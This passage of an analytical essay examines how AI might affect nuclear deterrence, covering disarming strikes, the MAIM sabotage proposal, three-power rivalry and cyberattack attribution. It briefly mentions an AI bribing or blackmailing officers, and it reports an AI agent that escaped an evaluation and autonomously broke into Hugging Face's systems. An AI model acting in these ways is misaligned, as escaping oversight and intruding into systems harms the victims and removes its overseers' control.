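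Some of these remedies are frightening in themselves. Police might find a smuggled bomb during a crisis, or a criminal might find it first. Fearon accepts that a race to restore the ability to retaliate could be dangerous as well as expensive. It would also be slow. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Vladimir Putin did not unveil Poseidon until 2018. If AI produced a workable disarming strike within a year or two, the victim would need countermeasures already in place. Fearon's third step is therefore much safer if AI changes armed forces slowly.

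### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which they bid by accepting risk. The side that cares more about the outcome can keep raising the risk of nuclear war even while it is losing on the battlefield.

Suppose two countries dispute an island. The defender values keeping it at 20 per cent of the value of avoiding a nuclear war, and the attacker values taking it at 5 per cent. The attacker should give up once the risk of nuclear war passes 5 per cent, and the defender only once it passes 20 per cent. Better drones would not change either limit, but they might still matter, because a defender who is losing the conventional battle has to take the next step that raises the risk of nuclear war.

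Fearon's first step, however, leaves out partial success. A defence that stops most incoming warheads still leaves its owner open to retaliation, but it reduces the expected damage and so raises the risk its owner will accept. By McNamara's 1964 estimates, 1,600 warheads reaching Soviet cities would have killed 118 million people, and 100 would have killed 25 million. If the attacker's losses fell in the same proportion, it would bid up to a 24 per cent risk instead of 5 per cent, and would outlast the defender in the example. An imperfect defence could therefore let its owner win an auction even if nuclear war were still not survivable in any ordinary sense.

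Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect everything. Fearon expects that AI could help a country seize marginal territory, or territory belonging to a country without nuclear weapons. He mentions that China might use AI-enhanced targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI doesn't resolve the long-standing uncertainty about whether the United States would risk nuclear war over Taiwan.

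### Finding the submarines

Edward Geist makes a stronger claim against the feasibility of a disarming strike. According to Fearon, Geist thinks no computer could solve the sensor fusion problem such a strike requires, which is combining readings from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* also considers how AI could help a country hide its forces.

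The hard part is working out which readings come from the same object. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶, ways to match the readings. A computer can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but adding objects and decoys makes the problem grow very quickly. Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no machine could solve some versions of the problem. Fearon makes the weaker claim that a victim could make it extremely hard.

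The weaker claim is easier to defend. Results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and many depend on unproven conjectures. An attacker would be satisfied with a good approximation. But Geist also relies on missing information, which more computing can't supply. If ten submarines and ninety decoys give off exactly the same signals, the attacker must destroy all hundred.

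The attacker must also find all the submarines at the same time. A submarine travelling at five knots can be anywhere in an area larger than Greece a day after it was last detected. Even if the attacker knew where all ten real submarines were and had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived.

### The case that AI could break deterrence

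MAIM comes from a 2025 proposal by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They proposed it because they expect superintelligence to give its first owner an overwhelming advantage. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their comparison of this advantage to the one Spanish conquerors had over the Aztecs.

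Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They name missile defence, drones and destructive cyberweapons as possible "superweapons", but their argument does not depend on any one of them. A country with AI scientists far better than any human could invent and deploy weapons faster than its rivals could respond. This directly challenges Fearon's third step, because a countermeasure to today's threat is no use if three new threats appear before it is ready.

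An attacker could try to find submarines, shoot down missiles or disable the command systems that order a launch. Fearon mostly considers these methods separately and has good answers to each, but a combination could work much better. Suppose a country has 600 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30, while a defence that stopped 99 per cent of all 600 would let six through. If the attacker used both, the defence would face only 30 warheads, and the chance of at least one getting through would be 26 per cent. That would still be a terrible risk of losing a city, but the attacker would have reduced it to that level with two imperfect systems.

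Attacks on command systems worry many people more, because they could disable every weapon at once, however well each was hidden. Fearon thinks governments could keep these systems off outside networks and rely on codes printed on paper. He adds that a disabled system can recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. As an even simpler precaution, each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. An AI might try to bribe or blackmail officers instead. Fearon admits he has no remedy if AI could reliably take control of people, though in that case nuclear weapons would be a small part of the problem.

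*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes superintelligence would break deterrence should be afraid to race for it. The paper takes this belief from Americans who want to win the race and does not try to prove it. If superintelligence would leave China and Russia unable to retaliate, both have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before it arrives. The two countries might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war.

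Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, they might not notice the project, or they might expect to win the race themselves. They think that the first two are unlikely if the race is as important as its supporters say, and that the third requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

Together, their reasoning and Fearon's give countries reasons not to race. If nuclear retaliation survives superintelligence, being first does not let a country disarm its rivals, so the military case for racing is much weaker. Otherwise, racing gives rivals a reason to attack. A country could still race because it wants better AI for its economy or fears that a rival would ignore both arguments.

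### Fear of an impossible strike

Kreps and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

A simple comparison shows how. Suppose that a government believes there is a probability *a* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it will lose L. If it attacks first, it will lose S to retaliation. Attacking looks better if

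a > S / L.

When neither side can disarm the other, S is about as large as L, so a government would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. If it believes that striking first would halve its losses, it only has to think the chance of an attack is just over 50 per cent. Each side also knows that the other may be making the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be suspicious. Only beliefs about S and L enter the comparison, so a government that wrongly believes a disarming strike would work can be as tempted to launch one as a government that is right.

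Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, and that mutual fear during a crisis is the greater danger. Governments may also respond to that fear by making their own forces more dangerous. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that accurate American missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if contact with the leadership failed. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch in a hurry, but it created a new way for a war to start by mistake.

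If AI causes similar fears, governments could respond by putting more missiles on alert, giving local commanders permission to fire, or automating part of the decision. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain but also makes accidents more likely.

### Three large arsenals, and countries with none

The nuclear balance among the United States, Russia and China is changing even without advanced AI. China's stockpile grew from about 2 per cent of the American one in 1989 to roughly 16 per cent in 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has also built more than 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts. Katzke and Futerman note that the build-up has led some analysts to doubt China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

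This growth probably strengthens deterrence by retaliation. A larger and more varied Chinese force is harder to destroy, with or without AI, and China no longer depends on an attacker's doubts about whether a few old missiles would survive. A country that used much of its arsenal to disarm China would also have to face the third power, Russia, with what was left.

Arms control becomes much harder, however. Suppose that the three countries have a, b and c warheads, and that the first two each want as many as both of their rivals together. Then

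a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c.

Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2c, so both can be satisfied only if the third country has no weapons. Two superpowers could agree on equal numbers, as they tried to do in the 1970s, but three countries cannot each match the other two combined. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. Aiming two warheads at each of 300 Chinese silos would use almost two-fifths of that limit.

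The problem disappears, and the three-way balance is stable, if each country wants only to be able to retaliate. McNamara's figures showed that a few hundred warheads do most of the damage that thousands would, and additional enemy missiles do not make a submarine easier to find. The balance becomes unstable if governments plan to destroy one another's forces, and American planners have always wanted some ability to do that as well as to retaliate.

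Several countries with large AI ambitions have no nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Canada rely on American protection. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have bought huge numbers of chips but have no comparable treaty guarantee, and neither does Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Fearon's argument applies to these places only as far as an ally's promise to defend them is believable. Russia, by contrast, has thousands of warheads but no leading AI company, so it can deter an invasion but is unlikely to keep up in an AI race.

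### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a country that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to threaten the project, then sabotage it, and escalate if sabotage fails. They liken this to mutual assured destruction, in which both sides meet McNamara's standard of assured destruction, but the two kinds of deterrence differ at every step.

| Step | MAIM | Mutual assured destruction |
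|---|---|---|
| Observe | a dangerous AI project | an incoming nuclear attack |
| Threaten | to disable the project | to devastate the attacker's country |
| Act | before the rival succeeds | after the rival attacks |
| Escalate | from hidden cyberattacks to open war | from limited nuclear use to general nuclear war |

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ, calling MAIM a form of pre-emption and comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They also expect MAIM to be needed for only some years, until rivals can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

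The closest precedent in the Cold War triangle for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the American debate in 1963 and 1964 over whether to attack China's nuclear sites. Critics of MAIM raise the same objections that restrained Washington then: an attack might miss some targets, delay the rival's program only briefly and start a wider war.

#### Seeing a bid for dominance

A threat works best if the rival knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, because thousands of AI systems designing their own successors could turn a small lead into a huge one. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and considers its main flaw to be the lack of clear red lines that rivals can monitor.

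Companies automate their research gradually, as Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of the work show, so it is hard to say at what share a rival should attack. Abecassis also worries that a rival that waits until research is fully automated may have very little time left to respond. He considers it circular to claim that threats of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, because a country needs the information from inspections to know when to make the threat.

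Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact thresholds for retaliation. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might draw a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be. Rivals could make their warnings more precise through talks.

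The power-grid example is of limited help because a company that trains a better programming model might cross a red line without knowing that anyone had set one. A country that shuts down a rival's electricity at least knows that it is attacking, even if it does not know what the response will be.

Poor information is another problem. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. For example, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence.

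Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid, that analysts would detect it 90 per cent of the time, and that they raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

About two in three alarms about AI projects would be false. Radar operators in the Cold War could also get false alarms, but they could find out within half an hour whether the missiles were real, while a false alarm about an AI project might last for months.

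#### Would sabotage be enough?

Threatening to stop a rival's project is deterrence by denial, since the rival loses only what it hoped to gain, while threatening to hurt the rival in other ways is deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks denial is usually more stable, but doubts that sabotage could keep a determined country from getting superintelligence.

Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a training project lost the same share of its compute, a year's work would take about six weeks longer. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

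The RAND Corporation researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised another difficulty in an early critique. A country that gives up its AI project under threat loses the project, which is also what happens if it continues and the threat succeeds. Continuing at least offers some chance of success. If a project costs c, success would be worth G, and sabotage would stop it with probability q, then a government that cares about nothing else will continue whenever

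(1 − q)G > c.

If dominance is worth 100 times the cost of the project, then to deter it, sabotage must have at least a 99 per cent chance of working. When the prize is lasting security or world domination, MIRI's condition that the threat must outweigh the possible gain is therefore very hard to meet.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored several rounds of limited sabotage, other countries would have clear evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that attackers currently have the advantage, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security.

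An eight-month delay is enough for a saboteur that is seven months behind and wants to stay level, but it achieves very little for one that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. To add eight months to a year-long project by destroying computers, a saboteur would have to destroy 40 per cent of them and prevent their replacement, which is far more than Stuxnet managed. MAIM is thus more plausible as a way to prevent a large lead than as a way to stop AI development, though a country that used it to prevent a lead would have to keep repeating the attacks.

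#### From sabotage to war

If cyberattacks fail, MAIM calls for more severe measures, and Fearon's auction then begins to apply to the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the saboteur might itself be deterred. The United States declared in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, which Wildeford and Delaney take to include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

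Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr likewise doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research obsessively and a misunderstanding could start a war. A country that finished its superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so both would feel pressure to move early.

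Wildeford and Delaney list other differences from nuclear deterrence, including uncertainty about who carried out an attack and whether the victim could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these points are irrelevant because MAIM relies on pre-emption. A developer may hold back if it expects somebody to ruin the project, even if it does not know who. They answer much of the remaining criticism by arguing that bad information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least offers ways to manage the danger through gradual escalation, talks and verification.

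MAIM's proponents are right that the incentive for sabotage would exist without their proposal. But gradual escalation still leaves a dilemma. A threat limited to cyberattacks is believable but may be too weak to stop a country that expects enormous gains. A threat of missile strikes is strong enough to matter but hard to believe, because the victim could answer with nuclear weapons. Cold War deterrence faced a similar difficulty over Berlin, where the United States threatened a nuclear war that it had every reason to avoid. Deterrence had more success there because the Soviet Union could avoid the risk by leaving things as they were, while under MAIM an AI power has to stop something it already does every day.

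Oscar Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, is less dismissive. Delaney assigns rough probabilities to three claims, each assuming the earlier ones: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

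Delaney gives 25 per cent as the chance that sabotage will slow AI by six months or more, but the same numbers imply 42 per cent, because the second claim already includes a six-month delay. The 25 per cent is the chance that sabotage causes this delay and the United States gives way. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one person's guesses, but someone who accepted them would have to weigh a one-in-four chance of MAIM working against a one-in-six chance of a dangerous confrontation.

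### Three possible saboteurs

Most analysis of MAIM considers only the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models them as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where both are better off if they cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but each gains from sabotage whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the conflict worse. Shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible. A third country changes the problem because sabotage then also affects a country that is neither the attacker nor the victim.

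Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Russia would also lose little if the United States attacked its data centres in return, and its nuclear weapons discourage a much more severe response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

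China would then be tempted to let Russia take the risk. This is a free-rider problem, which a standard model of volunteering describes. Suppose that n countries would each gain G if somebody stopped a dangerous project, and that whoever does it pays a cost k, mainly the risk of retaliation. If only one country can act, it will do so whenever k is less than G. If several can, and they are alike and cannot coordinate, each will act with a probability that makes the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody acts is then

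(k / G)^(n / (n − 1)).

If k is 40 per cent of G, a single potential saboteur will certainly act. With two, there is a 16 per cent chance that neither does, and with three, a 25 per cent chance that none does. A developer might therefore have less to fear from several hostile rivals than from one.

Differences between real rivals help deterrence, because the country with the most to lose and the least to fear will probably act, and the others will know it. But the country that others hope will act may decline, as Khrushchev did when Kennedy sounded him out about China in 1963.

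False alarms also become more frequent as more countries watch each other. If two countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one of them does so is 19 per cent. More countries could therefore mean more attacks on harmless projects and less certainty that anyone would stop a dangerous one.

Sabotage also changes who is ahead. If the United States leads China by seven months and Russian sabotage sets it back ten, China then leads by three months without having done anything. Russia may then need to sabotage China too. The United States would have reason to suspect that China had encouraged the attack, and might retaliate against both or against the wrong one. Much of the benefit of sabotage may therefore go to a third country that took no risk, whereas a successful saboteur would keep it if there were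 only two powers.

One solution is to share the burden. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes that a coalition agree on safety and security standards and on graded penalties for breaking them. Members could start by refusing to sell chips or by disabling them remotely, and threaten force only in extreme cases. Brundage distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the target would know which rule it had broken. But if the coalition excluded one of the three strongest powers, that power might see it as two rivals combining against it.

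### Riding it out

Resilience offers a way to deter attacks without threatening anyone's AI project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

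Mazarr has proposed a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's projects closely and keep investing enough not to fall far behind. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres and prepare its hospitals, power stations and other services to keep working during an attack.

These strategies conflict with MAIM over how well countries should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against strengthening them in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might choose to keep their cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals could watch a project and disable it without missiles.

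Both views have a Cold War precedent, because the superpowers protected their missiles but agreed in 1972 to leave most of their cities undefended. MAIM treats a data centre like a city, whose vulnerability reassures the other side, while Rideout treats it like a missile, which has to survive so that nobody is tempted to attack it. A data centre is not quite like either, because it may run a country's hospitals and banks and also train the model that its rivals fear.

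Resilience has a practical advantage with three or more powers because a country that protects its own data centres gets most of the benefit, whoever attacks, and so has less reason to wait for others to act. It also does not need to know exactly what its rivals are building. But resilience cannot stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and other powers may decide that they must attack a well-protected project soon or lose the chance.

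Mazarr accepts this risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving any country a sudden chance to dominate the rest. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 casts some doubt on that assumption. Even if they are right, factories will still have to produce new weapons and armed forces will have to adopt them, and the obstacles to a disarming strike that Fearon describes will remain. Secure nuclear forces give resilience time to work, so Rideout is most convincing for the United States, China and Russia. Japan or the United Arab Emirates could protect its data centres just as thoroughly but would still have no nuclear forces of its own to deter an invasion.

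## Would a victim know who had attacked?

A superpower hit by a large nuclear strike during the Cold War would almost certainly have known who launched it. A country that suffers a cyberattack on its AI project may have several plausible suspects, any of whom could have forged the evidence. This makes attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to respond, more difficult. Threats of punishment depend on attribution, because a government that expects someone else to be blamed has little reason to fear retaliation.

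### Tracing a nuclear attack

Only five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons by 1969, and only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch hundreds of missiles at once. The victim of a large attack would therefore have known who launched it from its size.

Missiles could also be traced to where they were launched. From the early 1970s American satellites could detect the heat of a launch within a short time, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and England could then track the warheads. The Soviet Union built similar radars and later launched its own satellites. China had neither, but in 1969 only one country was likely to attack it.

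If a bomb had arrived by ship or lorry, investigators would have had to rely on its radioactive debris. Scientists had already used debris to detect the first Soviet test and to identify the uranium in China's first bomb. They can compare it with debris from earlier tests. This takes days or weeks and is most useful when the bomb's owner has already tested a similar one in the open air.

Warning systems could still be wrong about whether there was an attack. A case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, describes how the Soviet satellite system reported an incoming American attack in the early hours of 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted whether the missiles existed, not whose they were. He judged the report a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles.

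### Catalytic war and an unexplained flash

A single explosion would have been harder to attribute, and strategists worried that a third party might exploit this to start a catalytic war, in which it provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. The name comes from chemistry, as the Nautilus Institute's *non state terrorism and inadvertent nuclear war* explains, and the American strategist Herman Kahn was discussing the idea in 1960. If one missile from an unidentified submarine had destroyed an American city, Washington might have blamed Moscow, and China might have hoped to gain from a war between its two enemies.

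This was far-fetched because China had no missile submarine on patrol. Still, Soviet officials either feared such a plot or found it useful to say they did. In July 1970, during arms talks in Vienna, they privately suggested that the two superpowers act together against any third nuclear power that made a "provocative" attack. Washington took this as a proposal for an alliance against China and refused.

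The two governments settled for a narrower agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. They signed it on 30 September 1971, without China, and it still applies. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war, and to do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Each also agreed to announce test launches of missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

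A guilty government could have lied over the hotline. But both superpowers could retaliate even after absorbing an attack, so neither had to respond to a single explosion before investigating it. Being able to wait probably did more to prevent a catalytic war than their promise to call each other.

The hardest real case to attribute began on 22 September 1979, when an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two pulses of light because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded this pattern 41 times before, each time from a nuclear test. American aircraft searched for radioactive debris but found none. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, and that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite. Many intelligence analysts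 disagreed. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. Others suspected South Africa or both countries together, but no government has admitted responsibility.

The usual methods failed because there was no missile to track, the aircraft's filters held no debris, and Israel, the main suspect, has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Carter also had political reasons not to accuse Israel, whose peace treaty with Egypt he had just helped to negotiate. But the flash had hurt nobody, so he did not have to choose a country to punish. A bomb in a city would have left far more evidence. Cold War attribution was therefore reliable for the attack the superpowers most feared, and doubtful mainly for small events far from witnesses.

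### Machine, operator and state

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, points out that the question "who did it?" can have three different answers.

- The machine is the computer and software that carried out the attack.
- The operator is the person or group who controlled the machine.
- The responsible party, usually a state in the cases that matter here, ordered the attack or knowingly tolerated it.

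Investigators may trace an attack to a server in Brazil and find that the attacker had hijacked it from somewhere else. They may then identify the hacker without learning whether he was following orders, selling his services or working for himself. This matters because a government that ordered an attack deserves a different response from one that failed to arrest a criminal. Nuclear weapons raised the same problem, which is why the 1971 agreement covered unauthorised launches. But the problem was milder because governments guarded their warheads closely, so a Soviet missile in flight would normally have meant that the Soviet government had decided to fire it.

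AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, mainly make it harder to identify the operator behind an attack. Human hackers have habits that can help investigators identify them, such as keeping office hours, making mistakes in foreign languages and reusing nicknames. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant linked years of thefts to a Chinese army unit partly by following the online identities of individual hackers. An agent can work all night and write fluently in any major language. Its behaviour may reveal which model it runs on, but thousands of people may have access to that model. An agent may also do something that nobody told it to do, so investigators could find its owner and still misjudge the owner's intentions.

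AI can also make an attacker easier to find. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see which account is using it and what the user has asked for. It can't see this if the attacker runs an open-weight or stolen model on their own computers.

### Three recent cases

Anthropic had this kind of access in September 2025, when it detected a spying campaign that used Claude. It could examine the accounts and instructions behind the attacks, which the roughly thirty targets could not. In November it publicly attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But it published little of the evidence connecting the accounts to the Chinese state, so outsiders had to trust its judgement about which state was responsible, the part of attribution that matters most for retaliation.

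In July 2026 a victim identified the type of attacker but not its owner. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and the company had analysed it largely with its own AI. But it did not know which model was responsible, as Cyber Daily notes. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a model that had broken out of an evaluation. The hacking had taken place between 9 and 13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), so the public learned whose agents they were eight days after it ended. OpenAI chose to disclose this, but a government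 laboratory whose agent had damaged a rival's project might have kept quiet, and the rival might reasonably have mistaken an accident for a deliberate attack.

The third case shows how fast attribution can be when investigators know the suspect well. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, blamed a North Korean hacking unit the same day. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that the firm had "high confidence" in this judgement because several features of the theft matched those of earlier thefts, including one of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI issued a statement, quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, that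 held North Korea itself responsible, not just a group of hackers.

North Korea denied involvement in the Binance hack. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused Washington of blindly linking her country to cybercrime (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*).

*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had to work around missing evidence because, according to Binance's chief executive, the attacker had destroyed tools and traces. The analysis firm Elliptic thought that human-supervised automation, not an AI agent, was moving the stolen money. Greig also quotes Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers, as saying that they quickly hand what they steal to Chinese criminals. Anyone who traces the money after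 that is watching the launderers, who may have had no part in the theft, so a careless investigator could blame the wrong country even with accurate evidence.

### What forged evidence does to a victim's beliefs

Suppose somebody sabotages a country's AI project. Before looking at the evidence, the government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that country A did it, 30 per cent that B did, and 20 per cent that C did. Its investigators then find software that resembles A's. They estimate that such traces would turn up in 60 per cent of attacks by A and 40 per cent of attacks by B or C, because either could copy A's software to shift the blame.

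Bayes' rule multiplies each suspect's prior probability by the chance of finding the evidence if that suspect is guilty, then divides by the total for all three. For A, this gives

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.60.

The discovery raises the probability that A is guilty from 50 to only 60 per cent. The table compares this result with two other cases. In the first, the evidence is hard to fake and appears in only 1 per cent of attacks by B or C. In the second, A knows it is the chief suspect and hides its traces better, so they appear in only 40 per cent of its attacks, while B and C plant them in 60 per cent of theirs.

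| Suspect | Before the evidence | Easily faked | Hard to fake | A hides, others frame A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 98% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 1% | 36% |
| C | 20% | 16% | 1% | 24% |

In the last case, finding A's software makes A *less* likely to be guilty. To interpret the evidence, the government has to guess how clever its rivals are and whom they would want to frame.

More evidence helps only if it comes from independent sources. Eight independent clues, each as weak as the first, would raise the probability of A's guilt above 95 per cent. If one forger planted all eight, the last seven would add very little.

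Whether the government should retaliate depends on what a mistake would cost. If punishing the guilty country is worth R and punishing an innocent one costs W, retaliation makes sense only when the probability of guilt is greater than

W / (R + W).

If retaliating against the wrong country does four times as much harm as a correct response does good, the government needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. At 60 per cent it should hold back, even though the saboteur escapes. If it retaliates against A anyway, there is a 40 per cent chance that A is innocent. The real attacker would then have started a catalytic conflict, in which two of its rivals weaken each other, without needing a nuclear weapon.

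Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence directly, because a country that expects to be blamed whatever it does gains less by holding back. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky model this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, if one country becomes more aggressive, victims suspect it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. The example above shows the same shift in suspicion. If investigators find easily faked traces of B, the probability of B's guilt rises to 39 per cent under the original suspicions. If A were a notorious aggressor, and the government had begun 70 per cent sure that A was responsible and 18 per cent sure of B, the same traces would raise the probability of B's guilt to only 25 per cent. B could then attack with less risk of being blamed.

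AI is likely to make convincing forgeries easier to produce. The Modern War Institute article mentions deepfakes of people in a country's nuclear chain of command and false signals fed into automated detection systems. Rendall and colleagues warn that large-scale deception, including by third parties, could make miscalculation in a crisis more likely. A forged order or radar track would be especially dangerous because leaders might have only minutes to check it, whereas they could spend weeks investigating a damaged AI project.

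### Why attribution may still be good enough

Attribution has improved a great deal. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea's TraderTraitor* describes the theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM in May 2024. The FBI (2024) and its partners did not publicly blame North Korea until December. The FBI took five days to attribute the Bybit theft in February 2025 and two to attribute the Binance theft. Governments may also have hard-to-fake evidence from spies or from access to a rival's networks. They often cannot publish it without losing the source, which makes it harder to persuade allies to join a response.

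Investigators have also exposed forgeries. In February 2018 malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained signs of North Korean work, but the security firm Kaspersky showed within weeks that somebody had planted some of them. The United States did not charge six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until October 2020, more than two and a half years later. A country whose AI project had suffered a serious setback could fall several generations of models behind in that time.

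Motive and context often matter more than technical clues. North Korea needs foreign money and has stolen cryptocurrency for years, so investigators had good reason to suspect it before they examined the Binance theft. If they began 80 per cent sure, even the weak evidence in the example would make them 86 per cent sure. Context would help less after an attack on an AI project. If an American laboratory were leading the race, China and Russia would both have a motive to sabotage it, and a commercial competitor might too. Investigators would also have few earlier attacks to compare with the new one.

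Large physical attacks are much easier to attribute. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry it out. Nearly the same argument applied to missiles in the Cold War. But some physical damage is still hard to attribute. In September 2022, explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations without naming a culprit, and Italian police arrested a Ukrainian suspect at Germany's request almost three years after the blasts. Ukraine's government denied any involvement, so even a convincing case against the suspect would not establish which state, if any, was responsible.

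### Punishing open attacks and blocking deniable ones

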